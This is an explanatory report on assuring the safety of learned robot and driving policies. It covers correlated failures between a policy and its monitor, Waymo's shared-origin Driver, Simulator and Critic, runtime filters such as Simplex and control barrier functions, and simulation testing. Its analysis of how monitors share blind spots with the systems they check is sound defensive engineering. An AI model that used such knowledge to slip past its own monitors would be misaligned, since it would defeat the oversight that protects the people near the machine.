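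The warehouse robot's stopping-distance check is a line of arithmetic, so engineers could plausibly claim only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a fault. With a policy that errs once in 10,000 hours, this contributes 0.1 undetected failures per million hours. If a camera that serves both the policy and the check causes both to overestimate the clear floor once in 50,000 hours, that adds 20 failures per million hours, and further work on proving the arithmetic would barely reduce the total. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes the same problem when a pallet blocks a camera's view, and suggests extra sensors, cautious behaviour around blind spots or physical limits on the workspace.

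Extra sensors help only against some faults. Software that combines camera, lidar and radar data often assumes that the sensors degrade independently, which is reasonable when sunlight blinds the camera and leaves the radar unaffected. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that break this assumption. A software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears healthy to a monitor that checks each one separately.

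Systems with separate sensors can still fail together because of their training data. If neither the policy nor the monitor has seen a rare event in training, both may misread it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened in the San Francisco crash. They add that such hard cases don't seem to become less frequent as developers work through them.

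### One foundation model behind driver, simulator and critic

Waymo adapts its Driver, Simulator and Critic from a single foundation model, which makes it the clearest test of how far developers should let layers share an origin. Waymo presents the sharing as a strength. The Simulator can generate realistic camera and lidar data from the model's explicit objects and road features, which also give the Critic something definite to grade. Sharing also lets all three use what a very large model has learned. A simulator built separately from less data might be independent but too unrealistic for its tests to be of much use.

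The objection is that the three may share blind spots. If the foundation model has never learned to represent a cable hanging low across a road, the Driver may fail to respond to one, the Simulator may never generate one, and the Critic may fail to flag the error in the log, so the system could pass every test despite the flaw.

In an example with invented numbers, a shared critic misses every event in a blind spot that accounts for 10% of dangerous events, and 5% of the others, so it misses 14.5% overall. A weaker, separate critic misses 30% of all dangerous events at random. The shared critic catches more on any single day, but if an event occurs three times, the separate critic has only a 2.7% chance of missing it every time. The shared critic misses events in the blind spot however often they recur, and those are the events that the Driver handles worst.

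It is unclear how closely Waymo's system resembles this example. Each model gets its own training after adaptation, and a critic that works from logs can use what happened next, which the Driver couldn't. Waymo also receives collision reports and rider complaints that don't pass through the foundation model. But Waymo's post gives no figures for how often the three models err on the same scenes. The shared Critic is a good tool for finding problems, but without those figures, its approval of a release is weak evidence that none remain.

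### How often models repeat each other's mistakes

Most of the recent measurements of correlated errors come from language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Each model was built by a different company, so buying the monitor from a different supplier doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

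It isn't clear how much a common lineage matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on errors when they share characteristics, and also when they are more accurate. The second finding suggests that progress may not solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), however, small models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others on numerical estimates. Correlations were high throughout, at 0.64 to 0.67 on the measures least affected by extreme items.

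When models' errors are correlated, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the right answer. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

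Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since unrelated models also tend to choose a tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this using a baseline built from other models' answers. It takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Before adjustment, this share ranged from 0.465 down to 0.021 across four example pairs. Some pairs are evidently far more diverse than others, and a developer can look for the more diverse ones.

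Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, study several object detectors on a car in the driving simulator CARLA. This is closer to braking for a pedestrian than exam questions are. They define coverage as the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, averaged over images, and certainty as the share that all of them get right. In one of their examples, two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. No voting rule can find the dog, because both detectors missed it, and the result of any rule must lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

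Coverage suits a safety argument because it counts the errors that all the detectors share. But it gives every object the same weight, so missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a child in the road. A developer would need coverage measured on objects the vehicle might hit, on real roads as well as in a simulator.

### What to measure before counting two layers

The most important measurement is the monitor's miss rate on the policy's own unsafe actions, but it takes a long time to collect because those actions are rare in normal operation. In 200,000 hours, the policy from the opening example would propose about 20 unsafe actions, and there is a 29% chance that the monitor would catch all 20 despite the common cause. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 unsafe actions without a miss, or 3 million hours of operation. For the far lower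 failure rates that life-critical software needs, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

Developers can speed up this measurement by replaying the policy's recorded errors to the monitor and generating more in simulation, but they can't replace it with a model. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) sensibly gives the driving policy one failure rate when perception works and another when it doesn't. It finds joint failures unlikely, but that result depends on the rates chosen for the model.

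Developers should also deliberately introduce faults upstream of both layers. They could delay every sensor by half a second, shift the calibration or cover a camera, then record whether the policy and the monitor fail together. They also need a reference outside both systems, such as human labels or a temporary extra sensor, because the logs won't show a blind spot that both share. A shared critic can be tested similarly, using dangerous events that people found without its help.

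A safety case that reports the benefit of redundancy as a percentage should also give the remaining failure rate. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the fraction of the reliability gain expected under independence that voting achieves. The same measure can be applied to the opening example, where an independent monitor would cut unsafe actions from 100 to 1 per million hours and the real one cuts them to 5.95. The real monitor achieves 95% of the expected gain, but it lets through almost six times as many unsafe actions as the developer calculated.

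These figures also go out of date when the policy changes, because a new policy makes new errors, and a monitor that caught the old ones may miss the new ones even if its code is unchanged. Until a developer has measured the overlap for the current release, the safety case needs an explicit allowance for common causes. Guidance in Britain's civil nuclear industry already includes such an allowance, recommending that assessors claim a probability of no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, however good the separate channels look.

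## Proofs about constraints and backup controllers

Probability arguments assign each safeguard a failure rate. Control engineers aim for a stronger claim about the constraint layer. They try to prove that, as long as certain assumptions hold, no command from the learned policy can make the machine break the constraint. Such a proof doesn't show how often the assumptions hold, so most of the remaining risk is that they fail.

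### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between an advanced controller, such as the learned policy, and a trusted backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. The switch is difficult to time because the module has to hand control to the backup before the machine leaves the set of recoverable states.

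Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 m/s towards a pallet, the module checks ten times a second, and the backup controller brakes at 1.6 m/s². Ignoring latency and margins, the robot needs 0.45 m to stop. At 0.48 m from the pallet it can still stop in time, so a module that checked only the current state would leave the policy in control. At the next check, a tenth of a second later, the robot is 0.36 m away, and even with full braking it hits the pallet at about 0.54 m/s.

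A better module predicts what would happen if the policy ran for one more step and the backup then took over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this test. The module rejects the command at 0.48 m, and the robot stops 3 cm short of the pallet.

The proof assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state. If the policy's command leads to another recoverable state, the module accepts it. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition it keeps the robot recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later step. It depends on the backup and the module, but not on how the policy works. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so a crash that stops all three programs removes the guarantee.

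Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance or simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a simulated manoeuvre must end where the machine can safely stay, such as at rest for a ground robot, in a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or in a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its forecasts are less accurate for longer manoeuvres. Checks prepared in advance run quickly, but they become too cautious when the calculations behind them are restrictive, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

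The backup can be a complex program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The backup proposes a complete recovery plan, and a module checks it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

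### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

A switch has only two settings. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid changes between them can wear out actuators, and that passengers may find the interventions abrupt. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The safe set is therefore every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and each command must satisfy

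ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the boundary quickly while h is large, but it must slow down as h shrinks. On the boundary itself, h may not fall at all.

At each control step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

find the command u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

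Suppose a robot is 1.0 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.4 m away, with α = 1 per second. Then h, the distance minus 0.4 m, is 0.6 m. Driving straight at the wall at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.6 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.2 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.6 m/s. At 0.7 m from the wall the permitted speed is 0.3 m/s, and the robot keeps slowing down as it nears the limit.

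*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theorem behind this. If h is a valid barrier function whose slope is not zero on the boundary of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps a machine that starts in the safe set inside it. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine out, the same controller drives it back. For h to be valid, every state the theorem covers must have an available command that satisfies the condition, and this is often the hardest part to establish.

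The wall example skips that part by assuming the robot can change speed instantly. With brakes that slow it at 1.6 m/s², dropping from 1.2 to 0.6 m/s takes 0.375 s and 0.34 m. By then the robot is 0.66 m from the wall, where the permitted speed is 0.26 m/s. Raising α to 2 would permit the original 1.2 m/s, but the robot would then have to brake at 2.4 m/s² to keep meeting the condition, which is more than its brakes can do.

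Engineers can solve this by including the braking distance in the function:

h = distance − 0.4 m − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 1.0 m and 1.2 m/s this gives 0.15 m, so the robot can still stop in time. For more complicated machines, Ames and colleagues describe how to calculate h by following an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and taking the safety margin at its most dangerous moment. The filter then relies on a backup manoeuvre much as Simplex does, but it can make a small correction without carrying out the manoeuvre in full.

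Better braking models don't help if the distance estimate is wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that the wall is 1.0 m away, but it is really 0.5 m away. The true value of h is 0.1 m, so the safe speed in the original example is 0.1 m/s, but the filter allows 0.6 m/s. If the half-metre error persists, the robot crosses the 0.4 m limit in about 0.2 s and touches the wall after 1.8 s. The value of h that the filter computes stays positive throughout. The theorem is still true, but it applies to a robot half a metre further from the wall. As with the stale map, a runtime monitor has to catch the error because, as Or notes, a barrier function cannot check its own state estimate.

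### Reachability and shielding

Simplex and barrier functions both need a safe set, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a way to compute the largest one. Engineers first specify which states count as failures. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the analysis as a game in which the controller acts to keep the machine as far as possible from failure while a disturbance, such as wind, pushes it towards failure. The analysis gives every state a number, which is negative if the controller can no longer guarantee that the machine will avoid failure.

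Because this set is as large as possible, a filter can leave the policy's commands unchanged inside it and intervene only at the boundary. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes this rule. A barrier function usually starts to limit commands earlier and more gently.

The drawback is that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) notes. With 100 grid points per variable, a cart with two position coordinates and a heading needs a million points. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10²⁸. Neural networks can approximate the solution for such machines, but the guarantee for the exact solution doesn't apply to the approximation.

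Shielding enforces rules about events and their order, such as "never enter the crossing while a forklift is in it". Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, describe the world as a set of states, and list how each action can change the state. A program then works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks or replaces those actions. Shielding suits discrete choices, such as entering a zone or opening a gripper, better than fine control of speed.

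The proof shows that the rule holds in the model, either always or with a stated probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object that both kinds of proof assume we know in advance how actions affect safety. They argue that this assumption fails in the environments of agents built on language models.

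### Driving rules and other people's behaviour

A wall stays where it is, but another driver may brake without warning. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, deals with this by setting limits on what other road users are assumed to do. For a car following another in the same lane, the rule is

minimum gap = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

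The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the rear car speeds up while reacting and then brakes only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as the rule accounts for. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5 s reaction time. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the gap must be 10.3 + 55.1 − 25.0 = 40.4 m.

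A car that keeps this gap and brakes as prescribed will not hit the car in front, provided those limits hold. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops in almost no distance, the gap would have to be 65.4 m. The rules as a whole are meant to prevent collisions if everyone follows them, and to ensure that a car which follows them doesn't cause one. Its passengers could still be hurt in a crash that another driver caused.

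Ames and colleagues describe a simpler following rule for adaptive cruise control, in which h is the gap minus a fixed number of seconds times the car's own speed. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, a two-second rule requires a gap of 40 m, almost the same as RSS. If the car in front is travelling at 10 m/s instead, the RSS gap rises to 59 m, but the two-second gap stays at 40 m because it doesn't depend on the front car's speed. A filter could enforce either rule perfectly, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

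All these proofs assume that the state estimate is accurate, or at least that its errors stay within a known bound. Their other assumptions differ:

| Method | What the proof shows | Assumptions about the machine | Assumptions about the fallback and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine stays recoverable whatever the advanced controller does | The module predicts each step and the braking correctly | The backup and switch work, and the backup's final state stays safe |
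| Control barrier function | A machine that starts in the safe set stays there | The motion model is right, and some available command always meets the condition | Obstacles behave as modelled; a separate fallback is needed if no command qualifies |
| Reachability | The machine can avoid failure from every state in the computed set | The dynamics and actuator limits are right | Disturbances stay within the assumed bound |
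| Shielding | The logical rule holds, always or with a stated probability | Actions have their modelled effects | The model covers every event that matters, and a permitted action is always available |
| RSS | A car that follows the rules doesn't cause a collision | The car reacts and brakes as fast as assumed | Other road users stay within the assumed limits |

These proofs isolate the effect of one layer, which fleet records rarely do. If their assumptions hold, the filter prevents every violation the policy would otherwise have caused. The number of crashes this prevents depends on two things engineers have to measure: how often the policy proposes actions that would cause a violation, and how often the assumptions hold when it does.

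### The cost of wider margins

If engineers can bound the error in the state estimate, they can subtract that bound from the measured distance, as in the warehouse robot's stopping-distance check. If the estimated distance to the wall is 1.0 m and the error is at most 0.3 m, the check uses 0.7 m and allows a speed of 0.3 m/s. Subtracting 0.5 m instead lowers the allowed speed to 0.1 m/s, which is correct for the bad estimate described earlier.

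This allowance restricts the robot even when its estimate is correct. With a 0.5 m allowance, the robot will never come closer than 0.9 m to anything it measures accurately, so it can't do a job that requires it to stand 0.5 m from a shelf. With a 0.6 m allowance, it can't move forward at all from its starting point.

Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under a disturbance, the condition protects only a relaxed, larger version of the safe set. In the wall example, a sloping floor might push the robot forward at an extra 0.05 m/s that the filter's model omits. The robot would then settle 0.35 m from the wall instead of 0.4 m. A small disturbance causes only a small breach, and engineers who know the disturbance's size can compensate by raising the limit to 0.45 m.

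A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, the policy may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps overriding it. The smallest correction is to stop, even though going around the obstacle would complete the task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about these stopping points, which are stable, so a small nudge doesn't free the robot.

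Constraints can also conflict. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft may have to cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. Separate filters for each constraint are easier to verify, but the aircraft then needs a rule for which takes priority. A combined filter may find a manoeuvre that satisfies both constraints, but it takes more money and time. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing filters by how often they intervene, how much they change the command and how large a safe set they leave. A count of violations is of little use without these measures, because a robot that never moves would satisfy most collision constraints.

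### Why "do not spill hot liquid near a child" is hard to formalise

To enforce this rule with a barrier function, engineers would have to express "safe" as a number that the robot can calculate from its sensor readings. The number would depend on how hot and how full the cup is, how the liquid sloshes, who counts as a child, and how close is too close. The robot would also need to predict how each command changes that number, including what happens if the child runs into its arm. Stopping abruptly, the usual fallback, may not help because it can cause a spill.

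*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) makes a similar point about manipulation in general. A fixed distance doesn't capture hazards such as spilling a liquid, toppling an object indirectly or leaving a container unstable, because they depend on meaning and on events over time.

Some researchers translate instructions into constraints that existing filters can handle. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language module converts free-form instructions into predefined constraint templates, a perception module locates the relevant objects in 3D, and a filter enforces the resulting constraints. *VLSA* (2025) builds a barrier function from the instruction and the camera image, and represents the robot's gripper and the obstacles as ellipsoids. In both methods the final check is mathematical, but its guarantee does not cover the translation.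 If the system fails to recognise a child, the filter will correctly enforce a constraint that leaves the child out.

Another option is to restrict the language model to choosing from certain types of action. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) applies this to pouring water. Conventional software plans the motion and checks it for feasibility and collisions before the robot moves. This stops the model from generating a dangerous trajectory, but the robot can still scald someone without colliding with anything.

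Tabbara and colleagues train the filter itself to take an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network estimates how close a proposed action will bring the robot to failure, and if that is too close, the filter looks for a similar action to use instead. In one simulated task, a robot had to place a block without touching the named objects. With no filter, it completed the task in all 50 scenes but hit a forbidden object in 76% of them. With the camera-based filter, it hit one in 46% and completed the task in only 40%. Giving the filter the objects' exact positions left the collision rate at 46%, so poor vision can't be the only problem. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the instruction.

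Even those tests used a distance formula to define failure, because current vision-language models weren't reliable enough to judge it. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 250 images that showed failures and 250 that didn't. The best overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6%, but it wrongly flagged 64.4% of the images without failures, so a robot that relied on it would often stop unnecessarily.

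Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover such a rule, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A system can check the instruction before the robot looks at the room, check for a child once the sensors have data, and check the motion of the cup only while the arm is moving. They concede that one component could run all three checks, but only as separate stages.

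Each of these stages covers a different danger, so one can't make up for another's failure. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 3%. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of each stage's failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating those rates from real operation as an open problem.

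A developer who needs a proof now can replace the rule with a stricter physical one. For example, the robot could treat every person as a child and every open container as hot, and keep open containers at least 1.5 m from people. It could then never hand anyone an open drink. Engineers could write this constraint as a barrier function that accounts for how far a spill might travel, but they would still have to show that the robot detects people and containers reliably.

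## Simulation studies of prediction and scenario generation

The proofs about constraints depend on assumed limits to other people's behaviour. For example, a car that follows RSS keeps a safe gap only if the car in front brakes no harder than the assumed limit. The prediction layer has to estimate what other people will do. Developers test it, along with the rest of the stack, mostly in simulation, because dangerous situations seldom occur in ordinary driving and are too risky to stage in large numbers.

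There is good evidence that simulation finds real faults, some evidence that it can estimate how often a system will crash, and very little evidence that fixing the faults it finds makes crashes in the field less frequent.

### Forecasting what others will do

A motion forecaster takes the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users, usually with a map, and outputs several possible paths for each of them over the next few seconds, with a probability for each path. For a cyclist approaching a junction, it might give 70% to riding straight on, 25% to turning left and 5% to stopping. The planner looks for a route that is safe if others follow their likely paths, and also if they follow unlikely ones that could lead to a crash.

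Researchers usually score forecasters by the average distance between predicted and actual positions, either along the whole path or at its end. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* that these measures are not related to safety. Suppose one forecaster is 0.3 m off in each of 100 scenes, and another is 0.1 m off in 99 scenes but 5 m off in the last, where a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The second has half the average error (0.15 m) but could lead the car to hit the pedestrian. The direction of an error also matters, because a 1 m error along an empty lane is harmless, while the same error sideways can wrongly put a cyclist outside the car's path.

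A driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had a crash of this kind in San Francisco in March 2023. An articulated bus pulled out in front of the car, and the rear section of the bus hid the front section. By Cruise's account, the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section, although the rear section was in plain view. The bus slowed, and the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph. No one was injured, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. One bad forecast like this would hardly change the average error over thousands of buses. A constraint check based on the measured distance to the rear of the bus, rather than on the forecast, might have made the car brake in time.

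A forecaster should also estimate its own uncertainty reliably. It is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Conformal prediction is one way to get a usable margin. Engineers rank, say, 999 past forecasts by error and use the 950th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 0.8 m, the planner stays at least 0.8 m from the predicted position, and the next error will fall within the margin at least 95% of the time.

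That guarantee holds only if the new scene comes from the same mix as the old ones, and it applies only on average across that mix. If 1 scene in 1,000 contains a partly hidden articulated bus, the margin could be too small for every such bus and still meet its 95% target. The forecaster also makes predictions many times a second, so a 5% error rate allows many errors in an hour of driving.

### Trying out actions in a world model

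A warehouse robot approaching a person could use its world model to compare three options, which are to continue, slow down or stop. The model generates a short prediction of what would happen under each option, and a scoring rule rejects any option whose prediction includes a collision. The robot carries out the first part of the best option, then repeats the process with new sensor data.

The planner's search makes the model's errors more dangerous, because it favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will go well. The planner can therefore choose a dangerous action even if the model is rarely wrong about any single one. For example, if the planner considers 50 dangerous actions and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look safe.

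Baraldi and colleagues looked at errors in scenes from six generative models. In one scene a car suddenly appeared from behind a truck, and in another the traffic lights floated in the air. The models averaged 2.3 to 2.7 out of 4, where 4 means realistic. Their lowest scores, 1.8 to 2.2, were for keeping objects the same from frame to frame. AI models did the scoring, which Baraldi and colleagues consider less reliable than human judgement, and newer generators may do better. But objects that appear or vanish are a serious problem for a safety check, because a missing object may be one the robot is about to hit.

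### From logs to a search for failures

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of detail at which engineers describe scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario might be "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a pause of 1 to 3 seconds, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that engineers can run it.

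When a human test driver takes over from the software, the developer can use the recorded drive to simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports the contacts predicted by these "what if" simulations alongside the real ones. However, recorded road users don't react to the simulated car. If it brakes earlier than the real car did, the car behind may drive into it, because the recorded car's motion doesn't change. Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones, but the result then depends on how realistic those are.

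Engineers can also alter recorded drives in simulation. Waymo's drivers perform a manoeuvre at a safe distance on a test track, and engineers then change the simulated positions or speeds to turn it into an emergency.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for failures in simulation. The program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It gets a reward when the system fails and loses points for each unlikely disturbance, so over many runs it moves towards the most probable way to cause a crash. Without the penalty, the search may find only implausible cases, such as a pedestrian who runs into the side of a stationary car.

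Even a learning program can struggle to find crashes, because almost all driving is uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a neural network control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. Ten times a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network made no progress with an ordinary learning method. It learned to cause crashes after Feng and colleagues discarded every moment at which a crash was not possible in the near term, which removed 99.3% of the training steps. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in. A crash like this exposes a weakness in the car only if a good driver could have avoided it.

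### Do simulated failures happen on a real track?

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated failures with tests on a real car. They tested Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in one scenario where the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Their program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe.

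Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California. In simulation, two were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were comfortably safe.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

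The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, which matters because about eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs. However, the sample is tiny. Even if the eight runs of the unsafe cases had been independent, which they weren't, 5 out of 8 would be consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 91%.

Individual runs matched the simulations less closely. In the one unsafe track run of a case that simulation had classed as safe, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. That simulated gap was the second widest of all seven cases, so the distance alone did not indicate a risk. Fremont and colleagues had picked the case because small changes to its settings led to failures in simulation, which suggests that engineers should check similar scenarios as well as the scenario itself. Repeated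 track runs of another case gave minimum distances from 3.4 m to 14.4 m, partly because a person triggered the dummy by hand.

In a single scenario, the track runs also exposed faults in the car's planning, perception and prediction software. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the car alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. The fifth ended in a collision because the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the sixth, the car moved forward because it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it.

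Later work has built on this approach, including Ničković's research on describing scenarios in a formal language. But Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Engineers could use it to decide where to look for failures, but a simulation without failures didn't rule out a failure on the track.

### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

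A list of failures doesn't tell a developer how often the system will crash. Simulating ordinary traffic would eventually answer that, but most runs would contain nothing of interest. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

n is the number of runs, and crashᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of that run's traffic is P(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the test.

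Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1 in 10 of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then 1 crash per 100,000 trips. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, the developer would expect 0.01 crashes and learn almost nothing. If the developer instead makes the cut-in happen on half the trips, about 50 of the 1,000 trips end in a crash, and each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million trips to produce as many crashes.

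The method works only if the test can generate every kind of crash possible on the road. Suppose the estimated rate is 1 crash in 100,000 trips, but the simulator contains no debris, which causes crashes on another 2 trips in 100,000. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000, and adding more runs will not correct the estimate. The real-world probabilities also have to be right. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as the developer believes, the estimate will be five times too low.

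Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to much more complicated traffic. Most simulated vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a trained network made one of them do something dangerous. On a 400 m stretch of two-lane road, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The new method needed 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. Across seven road layouts and distances, it needed about 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation. The simulated car being tested crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in ordinary traffic, and weighting the results corrected the estimate to the ordinary rate.

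Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, another open-source driving system, on two tracks in Michigan. The brakes, steering and road were real but the traffic was virtual, so the tests cover the car's handling of other vehicles much better than its ability to detect them. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, whereas testing in ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests for each.

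The researchers call the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average is the same as in their simulation of ordinary traffic. This does not show that the simulation matches real roads. The study varied other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems.

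The method has not made road testing unnecessary. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing the field testing that driver-assistance and automated driving systems need. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in every proposal and concluded that none could fully replace field tests. Continental funded the work and, as a car-parts supplier, would save money if field tests could be replaced.

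### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares the Waymo Driver with NIEON, its model of a sober, attentive driver. In each scenario, Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best of the three results, an advantage no human driver has. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

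Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict, and the Driver must at least match NIEON in every group. Engineers concentrate on scenarios of intermediate difficulty, because crashes that either every driver or no driver could avoid don't distinguish good drivers from bad. To check that each group can reveal this difference, they slow NIEON's reactions. If its failure rate in a group doesn't change by a statistically significant amount, they add more scenarios.

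The library also has to change with the operational design domain (ODD). When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona. In its data, pedestrians were eight to nine times as common in the new areas as in Chandler, and large groups of them were 50 times as common in San Francisco. Waymo added scenes in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

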